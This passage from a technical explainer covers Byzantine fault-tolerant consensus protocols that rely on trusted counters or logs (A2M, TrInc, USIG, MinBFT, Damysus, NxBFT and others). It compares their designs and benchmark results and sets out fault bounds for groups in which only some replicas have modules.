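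In return, the replicas had to take over the work that the TTCB had done for them. They again had to exchange votes, use timeouts to detect a failed leader and carry out view changes, and they could make progress only when the ordinary network was not too slow. They also still depended on every module being tamperproof. Veronese and colleagues describe this as an additional point of failure compared with ordinary Byzantine protocols, but consider it a real disadvantage only where an attacker can get physical access to a replica, because even hardware modules are hard to protect against someone who can handle them.

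## How do attested logs and trusted counters work?

A2M, TrInc and USIG all certify messages for their own host and differ mainly in how much they store. A2M keeps a log of what it has certified, while TrInc and USIG keep little more than a counter.

### A2M: a log that only grows

A2M stands for attested append-only memory. Chun and colleagues designed it as a set of logs, each with numbered positions. A filled position holds a value, usually the hash of a message, and a digest that summarises the log up to that point. The module computes the digest d_n for position n from the position number, the new value x_n and the previous digest:

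d_n = h(n ‖ x_n ‖ d_{n−1}), with d_0 = 0.

Here h is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ concatenates its inputs. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so if two replicas have appended every entry in turn and their digests match, their logs contain the same values in the same order.

The host can make five calls:

- append(q, x) puts the value x in the next free position of log q.
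- lookup(q, n, z) returns a certificate with the value and digest at position n. If that position is still empty, or the log has skipped or deleted it, the certificate states this instead.
- end(q, z) returns the same kind of certificate for the last filled position.
- truncate(q, n) deletes all entries before position n to free memory.
- advance(q, n, d, x) jumps ahead to position n and puts x there. The host supplies a digest d, which the module uses in place of the previous digest.

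The z in two of these calls is a nonce, a random number chosen by whoever makes the request. The module includes it in the certificate, which proves that the module made the certificate after the request.

Suppose a bank's log contains a deposit of 100 at position 1, a withdrawal of 30 at position 2 and a deposit of 50 at position 3. The host has already shown position 2 to replica A, and now tries to show replica B a withdrawal of 80 there instead. Appending the new withdrawal would put it at position 4, and advance accepts only positions above 3. The host can delete the entry at position 2, but the log never reuses the number, and later lookups only confirm that the entry is gone. The host cannot write its own certificate because it does not have the module's key. It could send B an altered copy of the log with the genuine certificate for position 3, but changing the second entry changes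 d_2 and therefore d_3, so the digest B computes from the copy would not match the one in the certificate.

The host might also try to hide the last deposit by claiming that the log ends at position 2. B can prevent this by sending a new nonce and asking for an end certificate. An old certificate for position 2 would contain the wrong nonce, and a new one would show position 3. Chun and colleagues also use this check on a file server with no other replicas, to stop it from showing some clients an outdated version of the files.

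The advance call lets a replica that has fallen behind continue its log from the current position after copying the missing state from its peers. After such a jump, a matching digest no longer proves that the module recorded everything that came before, because the host supplied part of the input. Chun and colleagues accept this because their protocols do not need that guarantee.

They tested A2M with a replicated file service, on which a client unpacked and compiled a small program. This took 29.5 seconds with three replicas and A2M, about 4% longer than with PBFT and about 24% longer than on a single unreplicated server. These times are for a very fast module, because the prototype ran A2M as an ordinary software library and added a delay of one microsecond to each call to represent the overhead of isolation. The prototype also left out the view change and used MACs. With digital signatures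 instead, the job took more than twice as long as with PBFT. When the researchers raised the delay to one millisecond, roughly the time needed to call another machine on the same local network, the job took 193 seconds, or 102 seconds if the host bundled several calls into one.

### TrInc: a counter and a key

Tamper-resistant memory is expensive, and an A2M log can fill up. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) therefore leaves the log with the host and keeps only a counter, a key and a few supporting items in the module. The name is short for "trusted incrementer".

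To certify a message, the host sends the module the message's hash h and the new counter value c′ that it wants. The module then does the following:

1. It checks that c′ is not lower than the current value c.
2. It signs a certificate that contains its own identity, the identity of the counter, the old value c, the new value c′ and the hash h.
3. It sets the counter to c′ and returns the certificate.

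The certificate covers every value above c, up to and including c′. If the counter is at 17 and the host asks for 18, the certificate covers only 18. If the host then asks for 25, the next certificate covers 19 to 25, and peers can see that the host has skipped six numbers. Each certificate starts where the last one ended, so no two can cover the same value, which is why a certificate must include the old value as well as the new one.

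The host may also request a certificate without advancing the counter. This certificate proves the counter's current value, and the host puts a peer's nonce in place of the message hash to prove that the certificate is recent. Peers can recognize such a certificate because c and c′ are equal, so the host cannot use it to send a second message under an old number.

The guarantee would fail if a host could delete a counter and recreate it at zero. TrInc prevents this with a second counter, which records how many counters the module has created and gives each new counter its identity. The module also keeps copies of its most recent certificates in case the host loses power before saving them.

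Levin and colleagues argue that a module can hardly be simpler than this. A module with fewer than log₂ n bits of memory has fewer than n possible states, so if it certifies n messages, it must certify two of them from the same state. When it certifies the second, its memory doesn't show that it has already certified the first, and a faulty host can exploit this to obtain conflicting certificates.

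Building A2M from TrInc shows that a counter can replace a log. Each log uses two counters, one for its highest position and one for its lowest. To append an entry, the host raises the high counter by one, has the module certify the entry's hash, and stores the entry and certificate on its own disk. It skips positions by raising the high counter by more than one, and deletes old entries by raising the low counter. For a successful lookup, the host sends the stored certificate without using the module. To prove which entry is the last, it also sends a new certificate for the high counter's current value.

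The host can damage or delete entries on its disk but cannot replace them, because the counter has already passed their positions. This version has no running digest, so a protocol that compares whole histories would have to include one in the entries.

The researchers ran both designs on a Gemalto .NET smart card connected to a PC through a USB reader. TrInc took 230 milliseconds to certify a new message with its private signing key and 129 milliseconds with a secret key shared by all the modules. A trusted administrator creates the shared key and encrypts it separately for each module, so the hosts never see it. An empty command took only 6 milliseconds to reach the card and return, so most of the time was spent on processing inside the card.

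Appending to a log took 188 milliseconds with TrInc and 552 with A2M, which writes more to the card's slow memory. A successful lookup took about 0.01 milliseconds with TrInc, because it didn't use the card, and 304 with A2M. A2M was faster only at deleting old entries. Levin and colleagues say such hardware is slow because it was designed to perform a few operations when a computer starts up. Their protocols may need it several times for every message.

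### USIG: the next number and nothing else

Veronese and colleagues designed the USIG (Unique Sequential Identifier Generator) module for their protocol MinBFT. It has two calls. The first, createUI(m), adds one to its counter and returns a certificate that binds the new value to the message m. The second, verifyUI(PK, UI, m), checks whether UI, a certificate from another replica's module with public key PK, is valid for m.

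If the certificates contain MACs instead of digital signatures, verifyUI has to run inside the module, which holds the shared key.

A TrInc host chooses the next counter value and can skip numbers, while USIG always assigns the next number in sequence. A USIG certificate therefore needs only one counter value, and a missing number always means a missing message. USIG has a single counter and no call for reading its current value. Veronese and colleagues consider it the simplest trusted service they can conceive of for this purpose, since its state is one natural number and a key.

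### Detecting or preventing equivocation

Unique numbers alone do not stop a faulty leader from contradicting itself. Suppose it certifies "request x goes in slot 9" and gets number 47, then later certifies "request y goes in slot 9" and gets number 55. Both certificates are genuine. Bessani and colleagues describe two ways for the other replicas to deal with this.

They can detect the conflict by processing the leader's statements strictly in numerical order and refusing to continue if one is missing. The leader then has three options:

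- If it sends everything, the replicas accept x at number 47 and discover the conflict at 55. The two certificates prove that the leader is faulty, and the replicas ignore its later statements.
- If it withholds number 47 from some replicas, they stop after 46 and never get as far as y.
- If it withholds number 55, the replicas stop after 54, having accepted only x.

A correct replica does not accept y in any of these cases. MinBFT works this way, and each replica records the highest number it has accepted from each of the others. In normal operation, MinBFT uses the leader's counter value as the slot number, so a leader cannot propose two requests for the same slot in one view. During a view change, a faulty replica can still send two different reports of what it has seen. The reports will have different numbers, and the correct replicas will process them in the same order and reach the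 same conclusion.

The alternative is to prevent the conflict by fixing in advance which number each statement must have. The number depends on the view, the slot and the phase of the protocol, and every replica knows the rule. Chun and colleagues do this by keeping a separate log for each kind of message. The log position for slot n in view v is

v × 2^96 + n,

so each combination of view and slot has a position of its own. If the leader has put its proposal of x for slot 9 at the required position, it cannot certify y there, and the other replicas reject a proposal for slot 9 at any other position. A replica can therefore accept a valid proposal immediately, even if it has missed all the leader's earlier messages.

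Prevention makes it harder to work on several requests at once. A log or counter that has moved to slot 10 can no longer certify anything for slot 9, so Chun and colleagues require each replica to handle one request at a time. Bessani and colleagues point out that a separate counter for each phase lets a replica start proposing the next request while it is still committing the last one. Within each phase, the replica must still take requests in order.

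They also consider prevention more demanding because the module has to implement the numbering rule, but that depends on the design. A2M treats a position as an ordinary number, and the receiving replicas check whether it is the right one. The module only has to let its host skip numbers, which A2M and TrInc do. USIG does not, so it is suited to detection.

For prevention to work, the rule must also stop users from giving conflicting accounts. Levin and colleagues give an example from BitTorrent, where users trade pieces of a file and can gain by hiding some of the pieces they have. Suppose each user must certify the set of pieces it holds, with the size of the set as the counter value. Mallory gets piece a from Alice and certifies {a} as number 1. She then gets b from Bob and c from Charlie, certifies {b, c} as number 2, and shows this to both of them. She has used each number only once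 but has still hidden piece a from Bob and Charlie. Requiring each certificate to include the latest piece received solves this. Bob and Charlie then need separate certificates, which forces Mallory's counter up to 3 and shows that she has three pieces.

Replicas also need a rule for which counter to accept. If a module can create new counters, a faulty leader can certify x with value 1 on one counter and y with value 1 on another. In Chun and colleagues' design, each host announces its module's key and the purpose of each log during setup. Bessani and colleagues could not find an adequate rule in the description of two protocols that Gupta and colleagues published in 2023.

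### Where the module runs

Chun and colleagues list five ways to run A2M: as a remote service run by a trusted provider, a program isolated by its programming language, a separate virtual machine, part of the hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart), or dedicated hardware. The choice determines A2M's speed and which attackers it can withstand. All five options protect the module from an attacker who breaks into the application, but only the remote service and the dedicated hardware protect it from a malicious operator of the machine.

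Veronese and colleagues built several versions of USIG. One ran in a separate Xen virtual machine with no network connection and consisted of about a hundred lines of Java plus a cryptographic library. That is a small program to check, but the replicas also have to trust Xen and the virtual machine's operating system. Calling the module there instead of in the replica's own process reduced peak throughput by 6% to 16%, depending on the protocol and certificate type.

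Another version used a TPM. No single TPM command binds a counter value to a message, so the host opens a session in which the TPM increments its counter and then signs a hash of the log of commands it has executed. Other replicas accept the certificate only if the log includes an increment. Unlike the virtual machine version, this one protects against a malicious administrator.

The TPM took 797 milliseconds to produce a certificate and allowed only one increment every 3.5 seconds. Its specification required the counter to last seven years with one increment every five seconds, and Veronese and colleagues think manufacturers mistook this for a rate limit. A 32-bit counter could last seven years with an increment every 52 milliseconds.

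| Module | State inside the module | Where it ran | Time to certify a new message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2M | Several logs with recent entries and digests, a key | Smart card | 552 ms |
| TrInc | Counters, keys, recent certificates | Smart card | 129 ms with a shared key, 230 ms with a private key |
| USIG | One counter, a key | TPM 1.2 chip | 797 ms, at most once every 3.5 s |
| USIG | One counter, a key | Ordinary process without isolation | 0.008 ms with a MAC, 1 to 11 ms with a signature |

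Little of the delay comes from the counter itself, as the last row shows. An ordinary processor using a MAC can produce a certificate thousands of times faster than the smart card or the TPM. The tested hardware is old, but in 2023 Bessani and colleagues still described TPM counters as too slow for frequent updates.

Later designers therefore looked for hardware that was both isolated and fast. CheapBFT, a protocol from 2012, puts its trusted counter on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Hybster, published in 2017, runs TrInX, a counter similar to TrInc, in an SGX enclave on the main processor. Bessani and colleagues report that its capacity scaled well with the number of processor cores when each counter had its own enclave, but that counters sharing an enclave slowed each other down.

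## How do protocols reach agreement with 2f+1 replicas?

Chun and colleagues used A2M to build two modified versions of PBFT. A2M-PBFT-E (E for execution) protects only the replies to clients and still needs 3f+1 replicas. A2M-PBFT-EA (execution and agreement) also protects the messages between replicas, which reduces the number needed to 2f+1.

### Protecting replies, then votes

In A2M-PBFT-E, the replicas agree on the order of requests as in PBFT. After executing a request, each replica appends the request's hash to its log and sends the client the log certificate along with the result. The client waits for 2f+1 matching replies instead of the f+1 that PBFT requires. With up to f faulty replicas, the protocol is safe and live, like PBFT. With f+1 to 2f faulty replicas, it may stop making progress, but clients never accept conflicting histories.

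In the earlier group of four, the faulty replicas r1 and r2 cause r0 to put client a's request first and r3 to put client b's request first. With PBFT, both clients accept their results. With A2M-PBFT-E, client a needs certificates from r0, r1 and r2 that put its request at position 1, and client b needs the same from r1, r2 and r3. The modules of r1 and r2 can each certify only one request at that position, so at most one client gets its three replies. Any three replies also include at least one from a correct replica, so the result is correct.

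The two correct replicas still disagree, and the service may stop. An operator then has to find where the histories diverged, repair the replicas and restart them. Chun and colleagues think this is a good tradeoff for systems such as high-volume banking, where correct results matter even when the service is unavailable.

A2M-PBFT-EA removes this weakness. Each replica logs every protocol message before sending it, using five message logs in addition to the log of executed requests. All quorums shrink to f+1, but the protocol keeps PBFT's three phases.

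The view change becomes harder, because two quorums of f+1 may share only one replica, and that one may be faulty. A new leader may depend on it to learn what the old quorum decided. Chun and colleagues therefore add a round of messages in which the replicas jointly create a fresh nonce. Each replica must use this nonce when it looks up its latest log entries, so it cannot present an outdated certificate. It must also advance its commit log past the end of the old view, which prevents it from later helping to commit anything in that view. Chun and colleagues suggest this more complicated protocol for critical systems where each replica is very expensive, such as software for space missions.

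### MinBFT with three replicas

Veronese and colleagues simplified both the module and the protocol. Their MinBFT uses the USIG counter and needs only two phases. Suppose f = 1, replica 0 is the leader, and replicas 1 and 2 have processed everything that the leader's module has certified up to number 40. A client now submits request x:

1. **Request.** The client signs x and sends it to all three replicas.
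2. **Prepare.** The leader asks its module to certify a proposal for x. The module assigns it number 41, and the leader sends the proposal and certificate to the others.
3. **Commit.** Replicas 1 and 2 check the certificate, the client's signature and that they have not missed any earlier number. Each then sends all the others a commit message, certified by its own module, which repeats x and the leader's certificate. The leader sends a commit message too.
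4. **Execution.** A replica accepts x once it has f+1 = 2 commit messages from different replicas, including its own. It can execute x immediately, because it has already accepted all earlier requests.
5. **Reply.** Each replica sends its result to the client, which accepts it once two replicas have returned the same one.

The leader can propose further requests before x finishes, but the replicas accept them in numerical order. The replicas also record the last request they executed for each client, so they execute x only once even if the leader proposes it twice.

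Now suppose that the leader is faulty. It gets number 41 for x and sends this proposal only to replica 1, then gets number 42 for y and sends that proposal only to replica 2. Replica 2 cannot process number 42 yet because it has not seen number 41. Replica 1 sends out its commit message for x, which contains the request and the leader's certificate, so replica 2 can commit x as well. Both correct replicas now have two commit messages for x and execute it. Replica 2 then commits y and sends replica 1 a commit message containing y. Both replicas execute x and then y, even though the leader tried to create two histories.

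A leader can also stay silent. Because the client sent its request to everyone, replicas 1 and 2 have both started a timer. A replica whose timer runs out requests a view change. The group moves to the next view once f+1 replicas have requested it, which prevents a single faulty replica from removing a working leader. Replica 1 leads the next view. If it also fails to start the view in time, the replicas try the next leader and double the timeout, so a slow network doesn't make them replace leaders forever.

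### What a view change must carry over

A new leader must keep every request that a correct replica may have executed, in the same order. This is difficult when it can learn about those requests only from a faulty replica.

Suppose replicas 0 and 2 commit x, and replica 2 executes it, but all messages about x to replica 1 are delayed. Replica 1's timer runs out and it requests a view change. Replica 0 does the same, and replica 1 becomes the leader. Replica 1 needs reports from two replicas before it can start. The first two to arrive are its own, which does not mention x, and one from replica 0, which is faulty and tries to hide x.

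MinBFT requires each report to contain the latest checkpoint and every message the replica has certified since then. The replica's module must also certify the report. If replica 0 used numbers 41 and 42 for its messages about x, its report will have number 43 or higher. Leaving out those two messages creates a gap in the numbers, so replica 1 rejects the report and waits for replica 2's report, which includes x. If replica 0 leaves nothing out, replica 1 learns about x from replica 0's report.

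The new leader sends the other replicas these reports and the list of requests it derived from them. The replicas check the list by deriving it themselves, then execute any requests on it that they missed, and the new view begins. Request numbers in the new view continue from the new leader's own counter, so they may jump when the leader changes.

Checkpoints keep the reports from growing forever. At regular intervals, each replica certifies a hash of its state. Once f+1 replicas have certified the same hash, they can delete all earlier messages. A replica that has fallen too far behind copies the state from its peers.

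### Why one phase disappears

PBFT replicas need the prepare phase to compare the leader's proposals. A MinBFT replica that holds a valid certificate for number 41 knows that no other request can have this number in the current view, so it can go straight to the commit phase. Without the prepare phase, the protocol closely resembles Viewstamped Replication, which tolerates only crashes and which PBFT extended.

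This reduces the steps between replicas from three to two. Counting the client's request and the reply, MinBFT takes four steps and PBFT takes five. PBFT can reduce this to four by executing requests tentatively before the last phase ends.

Veronese and colleagues compared the protocols for f = 1 on Pentium 4 machines connected by a gigabit switch, with the module in a separate virtual machine. With empty requests and no faults, MinBFT's peak throughput was 10% higher than PBFT's. A single request took 2.3 milliseconds with MinBFT and 0.4 milliseconds with PBFT, but most of this gap arose because PBFT was an optimised C program. The team's own Java version of PBFT took 1.8 milliseconds. With added network delays of more than 2 milliseconds, MinBFT was faster than PBFT because it needed fewer steps.

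When the module ran on a TPM chip, a request took 1.6 seconds because the replicas had to wait for two certificates in a row. MinBFT still reached about 23,000 requests per second, but only by batching more than 20,000 of them while it waited for the chip to allow the next increment.

### Executing before agreeing

MinZyzzyva, from the same paper, saves another step by letting replicas execute a request before they agree on its order. It adapts Zyzzyva, an earlier protocol that needed 3f+1 replicas.

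The client sends its request to the leader, whose module assigns it a number. The other replicas check the certificate and the numbering, execute the request immediately and reply to the client. If all 2f+1 replies match, the client accepts the result. If the client has only between f+1 and 2f matching replies when its timer runs out, it sends f+1 of them to all the replicas as proof and waits for f+1 acknowledgements. In a group of three, a single slow or faulty replica forces every request through this longer procedure.

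A replica that executes early may also have to undo its work, because after a view change the new leader may leave out a request that only a few replicas had executed. The client has not yet accepted a result in that case, so the reversal is invisible to it, but programmers have to make the service's operations reversible.

MinZyzzyva had the highest throughput in the tests, about 30,000 requests per second, but also the longest response time on the local network, at 2.9 milliseconds. Its clients have to check certificates without a module, so it can't use the fast shared-key MACs that MinBFT used. Over slower networks, MinBFT was almost as fast as MinZyzzyva despite its extra step. With f = 1, a replica needs only its own commit message and the leader's, which arrives almost together with the proposal. Larger groups lose this advantage because they need commit messages from at least three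 replicas.

These protocols all require a module in every replica. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019), which presents another variant called SACZyzzyva, proves that modules cannot raise the number of tolerable faults unless more than two-thirds of the replicas have one.

### Leaving some replicas idle

A client needs f+1 matching replies, so while nothing goes wrong, the work of the other f replicas is unnecessary. CheapBFT therefore has only f+1 active replicas order and execute requests, while the f passive ones apply the state updates that the active ones send.

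With three replicas, CheapBFT keeps two active and one passive. If an active replica stops or returns a different result, the client cannot tell whether a given reply is correct, so the group has to bring in the passive replica. CheapBFT therefore still needs 2f+1 machines, but it saves computation and messages as long as they all work. *Damysus* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that CheapBFT takes three steps between replicas, one more than MinBFT.

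FastBFT (2019) also has f+1 active replicas, and it uses secret sharing to reduce the number of messages further. Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces that reveal it only when combined. The leader's enclave creates a secret in advance and gives each active replica's enclave one piece. A replica votes by releasing its piece to the leader. The leader can reconstruct the secret only if all active replicas have voted, so it can send the secret to everyone as a short proof that they did.

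FastBFT replicas don't need to send their votes to all their peers, so the number of messages grows in proportion to f rather than f². For f = 10, Decouchant and colleagues' formulas give 65 messages per request for FastBFT, 242 for CheapBFT, 462 for MinBFT and 1,953 for PBFT, including those that replicas send to themselves. But FastBFT needs five steps, which matters more when the replicas are far apart.

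### Several modules in one replica

A single counter puts everything a replica certifies into one sequence, even if its processor has many cores. *Hybrids on Steroids* (Behl, Distler and Kapitza, 2017) presents Hybster, a protocol designed around Intel SGX that gives each replica several trusted counters.

Hybster divides a replica into units called pillars, which share no state and can run on separate cores. A fixed formula assigns each slot to one pillar. With four pillars, for example, the first might handle slots 1, 5 and 9, and the second slots 2, 6 and 10. Each pillar has its own instance of the TrInX module and processes its slots independently. A faulty replica cannot use these multiple modules to equivocate, because only one of them can validly certify a message for a given slot.

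Hybster combines MinBFT's two phases with A2M-PBFT-EA's method of fixing in advance which number each message must have. MinBFT replicas send full message histories during a view change, and the memory these histories need has no known upper limit. Hybster avoids sending them. A faulty Hybster replica can conceal some of its own messages, but only those that don't matter for safety.

The Morning Paper's blog summary of the work, *Hybrids on Steroids*, reports a peak of 900,000 empty requests per second on four-core machines, though it also quotes a headline figure of more than a million. Comparisons with other protocols that the team built on the same code base are more useful. When running a coordination service, parallel Hybster handled 2.5 to 3 times as many requests as its sequential version, and 30% to 40% more than a version of PBFT with the same parallel structure. Most of the speed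 therefore came from using all the cores, and a smaller part from the trusted modules.

### Damysus: when a counter is not enough

HotStuff, a 2019 protocol that became popular for blockchains, changes the leader for every block of requests. Replicas send their votes only to the current leader, which bundles a quorum of them and sends the bundle to the group, so the number of messages stays proportional to the number of replicas. HotStuff needs 3f+1 replicas, and Decouchant and colleagues count eight communication steps per block.

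At the start of a view, each replica reports to the new leader the block it prepared most recently, which is the last block for which it saw a quorum of votes. An honest leader extends the newest of these blocks. Because the leader receives so little information about earlier views, HotStuff adds a phase in which replicas lock a block before they execute it. Once a replica has locked a block, it rejects any conflicting proposal unless that proposal builds on a block that a quorum prepared more recently.

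Decouchant and colleagues show that adding a simple counter to each HotStuff replica does not make 2f+1 replicas safe. Take three replicas, P, Q and R, of which P is faulty:

1. Q leads the first view. P and Q vote for block b and execute it, while R receives nothing.
2. P leads the second view. R reports that it knows only the initial block, and P uses this report to justify a new block, b′, that conflicts with b.
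3. R sees no reason to object. P and R vote for b′ and execute it.

P's counter has reached 4 by the end of the first view, and its next messages continue from there. In MinBFT, R would not continue until it had received the earlier messages it was missing. In HotStuff, this gap is normal, because P sent those votes to Q and R was not supposed to receive them.

Damysus solves the problem with two trusted services in each replica. The Checker certifies at most one message for each phase of a view and stores the latest prepared block. A replica cannot complete its vote for a block without storing that block in the Checker, and it cannot report an older block afterwards. The Accumulator takes f+1 reports from different replicas and certifies which report contains the newest block. Other replicas accept a leader's proposal only if it extends that block.

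To start the second view, P needs reports from two replicas. P and Q both have b stored in their Checkers, so any two reports include at least one that contains b. The Accumulator will certify b as the newest, so P cannot get a valid proposal for b′.

Since every acceptable proposal extends the newest prepared block, replicas no longer need to lock blocks. This removes a phase and reduces the number of steps from eight to six. An earlier design, HotStuff-M, also used trusted logs to work with 2f+1 replicas, but it took eleven steps and its logs grew with the number of messages. The Checker stores only a step counter, one block's view number and hash, and some keys. It is still more complicated than USIG because it must check bundles of votes and follow the phases of the protocol.

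The researchers tested each service separately on Amazon cloud machines in four European regions. They varied f from 1 to 40 and used blocks of 400 transactions with 256 bytes of data each. The figures are averages relative to basic HotStuff:

| Added service | Replicas | Core phases | Throughput | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 2f+1 | 3 | +59.7% | −35.9% |
| Accumulator only | 3f+1 | 2 | +19.3% | −16.6% |
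| Both (Damysus) | 2f+1 | 2 | +87.5% | −45.0% |

Having fewer replicas helped much more than having fewer phases. In Chained-Damysus, the replicas work on several blocks at once and execute a block when two consecutive blocks have followed it. Its throughput was 50.5% higher than chained HotStuff's.

The same four researchers published OneShot in 2024, another protocol that combines trusted execution environments with a rotating leader.

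### NxBFT: no leader and more trusting clients

In *Not eXactly Byzantine*, Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025) turned their earlier theoretical work on DAG-Rider into NxBFT, a complete system with no leader. In each round, every replica broadcasts a bundle of client requests certified with its trusted counter. Each bundle refers to bundles from a majority of replicas in the previous round. These references link the bundles into a graph, and all correct replicas gradually build the same graph.

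After every four rounds, the enclaves produce the same random number, which selects one bundle from the first of these rounds. An enclave reveals the number only when its host shows that a majority of replicas have completed the four rounds, so an attacker cannot prepare for the choice. If a majority of the bundles in the fourth round lead back to the selected one, a replica uses it as the starting point for ordering the requests by a fixed rule. Otherwise, it tries again after the next four rounds. The replicas do not have to exchange any votes beyond the bundles.

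NxBFT also makes a stronger assumption than the other protocols, namely that replicas may lie to each other but do not falsify results for clients. A client can then send its request to one replica and accept its reply. This assumption would not protect the bank customers in the earlier example. Leinweber and Hartenstein have in mind groups of regulated operators, such as transport companies that share a ticketing system, where clients would notice manipulation and the operators could correct it.

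They compared NxBFT with MinBFT and Chained-Damysus on servers with SGX, simulating longer distances by delaying messages. All three protocols used the single-reply rule and requests with 256 bytes of data. The table gives throughput in thousands of requests per second, with the average time between two decisions in brackets:

| Network round trip | Replicas | MinBFT | Chained-Damysus | NxBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
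| 0.15 ms (one data centre) | 3 | 69 (124 ms) | 223 (7 ms) | 439 (24 ms) |
| 0.15 ms | 40 | 11 (137 ms) | 36 (46 ms) | 178 (396 ms) |
| 35 ms (Europe) | 3 | 49 (120 ms) | 29 (150 ms) | 91 (352 ms) |
| 35 ms | 40 | 11 (153 ms) | 3 (323 ms) | 28 (1,404 ms) |
| 150 ms (worldwide) | 3 | 33 (111 ms) | 6 (1,641 ms) | 45 (1,299 ms) |
| 150 ms | 40 | 9 (137 ms) | 0.2 (766 ms) | 20 (1,680 ms) |

NxBFT has the highest throughput in every setting, but over long distances it decides much less often than MinBFT. MinBFT's leader can propose new blocks while earlier ones are still in progress, whereas the other two protocols must wait for a quorum before continuing.

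Much of NxBFT's lead depends on letting clients accept a single reply. In a separate test with ten replicas and empty requests, it handled 700,000 requests per second under that rule and 150,000 when clients waited for matching replies from a majority. Chained-Damysus fell from 600,000 to 100,000, and MinBFT stayed at 100,000 because its leader handles every request in either case. With forty replicas and clients that waited for a majority, NxBFT and MinBFT both handled 50,000. The researchers raised the load in steps of 50,000, so small differences would not show up. Leinweber and Hartenstein nevertheless see their design as evidence against the claim that trusted modules rule out highly parallel protocols.

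NxBFT also coped best with crashes. In a group of ten replicas receiving 50,000 requests per second, the researchers shut down three, one by one. The first was MinBFT's leader, and MinBFT stopped answering for about eight seconds before it could begin to replace that leader. The new leader never cleared the backlog during the test. Chained-Damysus became slower with each crash because the crashed replicas still had their turns as leader. With NxBFT, response times recovered as soon as clients had switched to running replicas. Bringing a crashed replica back is harder, since all the others have to take part. Achilles, a leader-based protocol from 2025, focuses on this recovery.

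*Committee Configuration Optimization for Parallel Byzantine Consensus in a Trusted Execution Environment* (Xie et al., 2026) describes a newer protocol, TopBFT, in which several committees of replicas order their own requests in parallel and a verification committee combines the results into one overall order. In normal operation, each committee needs only 2f active followers with trusted execution environments.

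### The protocols side by side

The steps in this table are those between replicas, without the client's request and the reply. PBFT and HotStuff are included for comparison.

| Protocol | Year | Trusted module | Replicas | Communication steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 1999 | None | 3f+1 | 3 |
| A2M-PBFT-E | 2007 | A2M log | 3f+1 | 3 |
| A2M-PBFT-EA | 2007 | A2M logs | 2f+1 | 3 |
| CheapBFT | 2012 | Counter on an FPGA | 2f+1, of which f+1 active | 3 |
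| MinBFT | 2013 (journal article) | USIG counter | 2f+1 | 2 |
| MinZyzzyva | 2013 (journal article) | USIG counter | 2f+1 | 1 if all replies match |
| Hybster | 2017 | Several TrInX counters in SGX | 2f+1 | 2 |
| HotStuff | 2019 | None | 3f+1 | 8 |
| FastBFT | 2019 | Counter and secret sharing in a TEE | 2f+1, of which f+1 active | 5 |
| Damysus | 2022 | Checker and Accumulator in SGX | 2f+1 | 6 |
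| NxBFT | 2025 | Counter and shared random numbers in SGX | 2f+1 | 4 for each attempt to decide |

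## What if only some replicas have a trusted module?

The protocols with 2f+1 replicas need a module in every one of them, which can be hard to arrange. Cloud providers offer TEEs only on certain machine types and in certain regions, and an organisation that replaces its servers gradually will have a mixture for a while. *Breaking Fault Lines* works out how many faults such a mixed group can tolerate. If m of the n replicas have a module, agreement under partial synchrony is possible exactly when

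f < max{n/3, m/2}.

In other words, the group needs either 3f+1 replicas of any kind or 2f+1 replicas with modules. The f Byzantine replicas may be of either kind. For a group of ten, the formula gives:

| Replicas with a module (m) | n/3 | m/2 | Faults tolerated (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.33 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 3.33 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 5 | 4 |

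In a group of ten replicas, the first eight modules don't increase the number of faults the group can tolerate. The ninth raises it from three to four, and the tenth has no effect because tolerating five faults would take eleven replicas. A group of 100 tolerates 33 faults with up to 68 modules. The 69th raises the number to 34, and every second module after that raises it by one more, up to 49. Three replicas tolerate one fault only if all three have a module, and five tolerate two only if all five do.

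The 2019 paper on SACZyzzyva proved that having fewer modules than this two-thirds threshold does not help, although *Breaking Fault Lines* later described the threshold as "previously overlooked".

### Why the first modules do not help

Suppose eight of ten replicas have modules, and someone proposes a protocol that would tolerate four faults. An attacker can defeat it by dividing the replicas into three groups. Groups 1 and 2 each contain four replicas with modules, and Group 3 contains the two without. The attacker controls only Group 3, and the network delays all messages between Groups 1 and 2.

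Groups 1 and 2 must each be able to decide without the other, because the other group's four members might all have crashed. The two Byzantine replicas in Group 3 send Group 1 messages supporting request x and Group 2 messages supporting request y, so Group 1 decides x and Group 2 decides y. The eight modules don't prevent this because they are all on honest replicas, which don't equivocate anyway.

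This is the split-brain attack again, and it takes only two liars to defeat a protocol that was supposed to tolerate four.

The attacker can divide the replicas this way whenever n ≤ 3f and m ≤ 2f. Groups 1 and 2, with f replicas each, have room for all the replicas with modules, so Group 3 has at most f replicas and none of them has a module. (If every replica has a module, Group 3 is empty, and the network can split a group of 2f without any liars, as described earlier.) With nine modules and f = 4, the division fails because Groups 1 and 2 have room for only eight of the nine replicas with modules. The ninth is in Group 3 and can support x or y but not both.

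The number of replicas needed depends on how many of the faulty ones can equivocate. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) studies networks in which at most t of the f faulty machines can do so. It assumes a known limit on message delays and no trusted hardware, but its results match the familiar numbers at both extremes. If every machine can reach every other directly, 2f+1 machines are needed when none of the faulty ones can equivocate (t = 0), and 3f+1 when all of them can (t = f).

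Under partial synchrony, the earlier counting argument also covers the cases in between. Two quorums of n − f replicas share at least n − 2f, and this overlap must contain more than t replicas so that at least one of them cannot vote both ways. That gives

n ≥ 2f + t + 1.

Lowering t by one therefore reduces the number of replicas needed by one. But adding a module often leaves t unchanged, because the attacker chooses which replicas to corrupt and will start with those that have no module. As long as f or more replicas lack a module, all f faulty replicas can equivocate. With ten replicas and f = 4, eight modules give t = 2, which would require eleven replicas. A ninth module lowers t to 1, and ten replicas are then enough.

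### Two kinds of quorum

To show that a protocol can reach the bound, *Breaking Fault Lines* lets either of two kinds of quorum settle a decision:

- A TEE quorum consists only of replicas with modules. It needs more than half of them, and at least f+1.
- A mixed quorum consists of any n − f replicas.

A leader uses whichever it collects first, so any two quorums must share a replica that cannot vote both ways, even if they are of different kinds. With ten replicas, nine modules and f = 4, a TEE quorum has five members and a mixed quorum has six. The possible pairs are:

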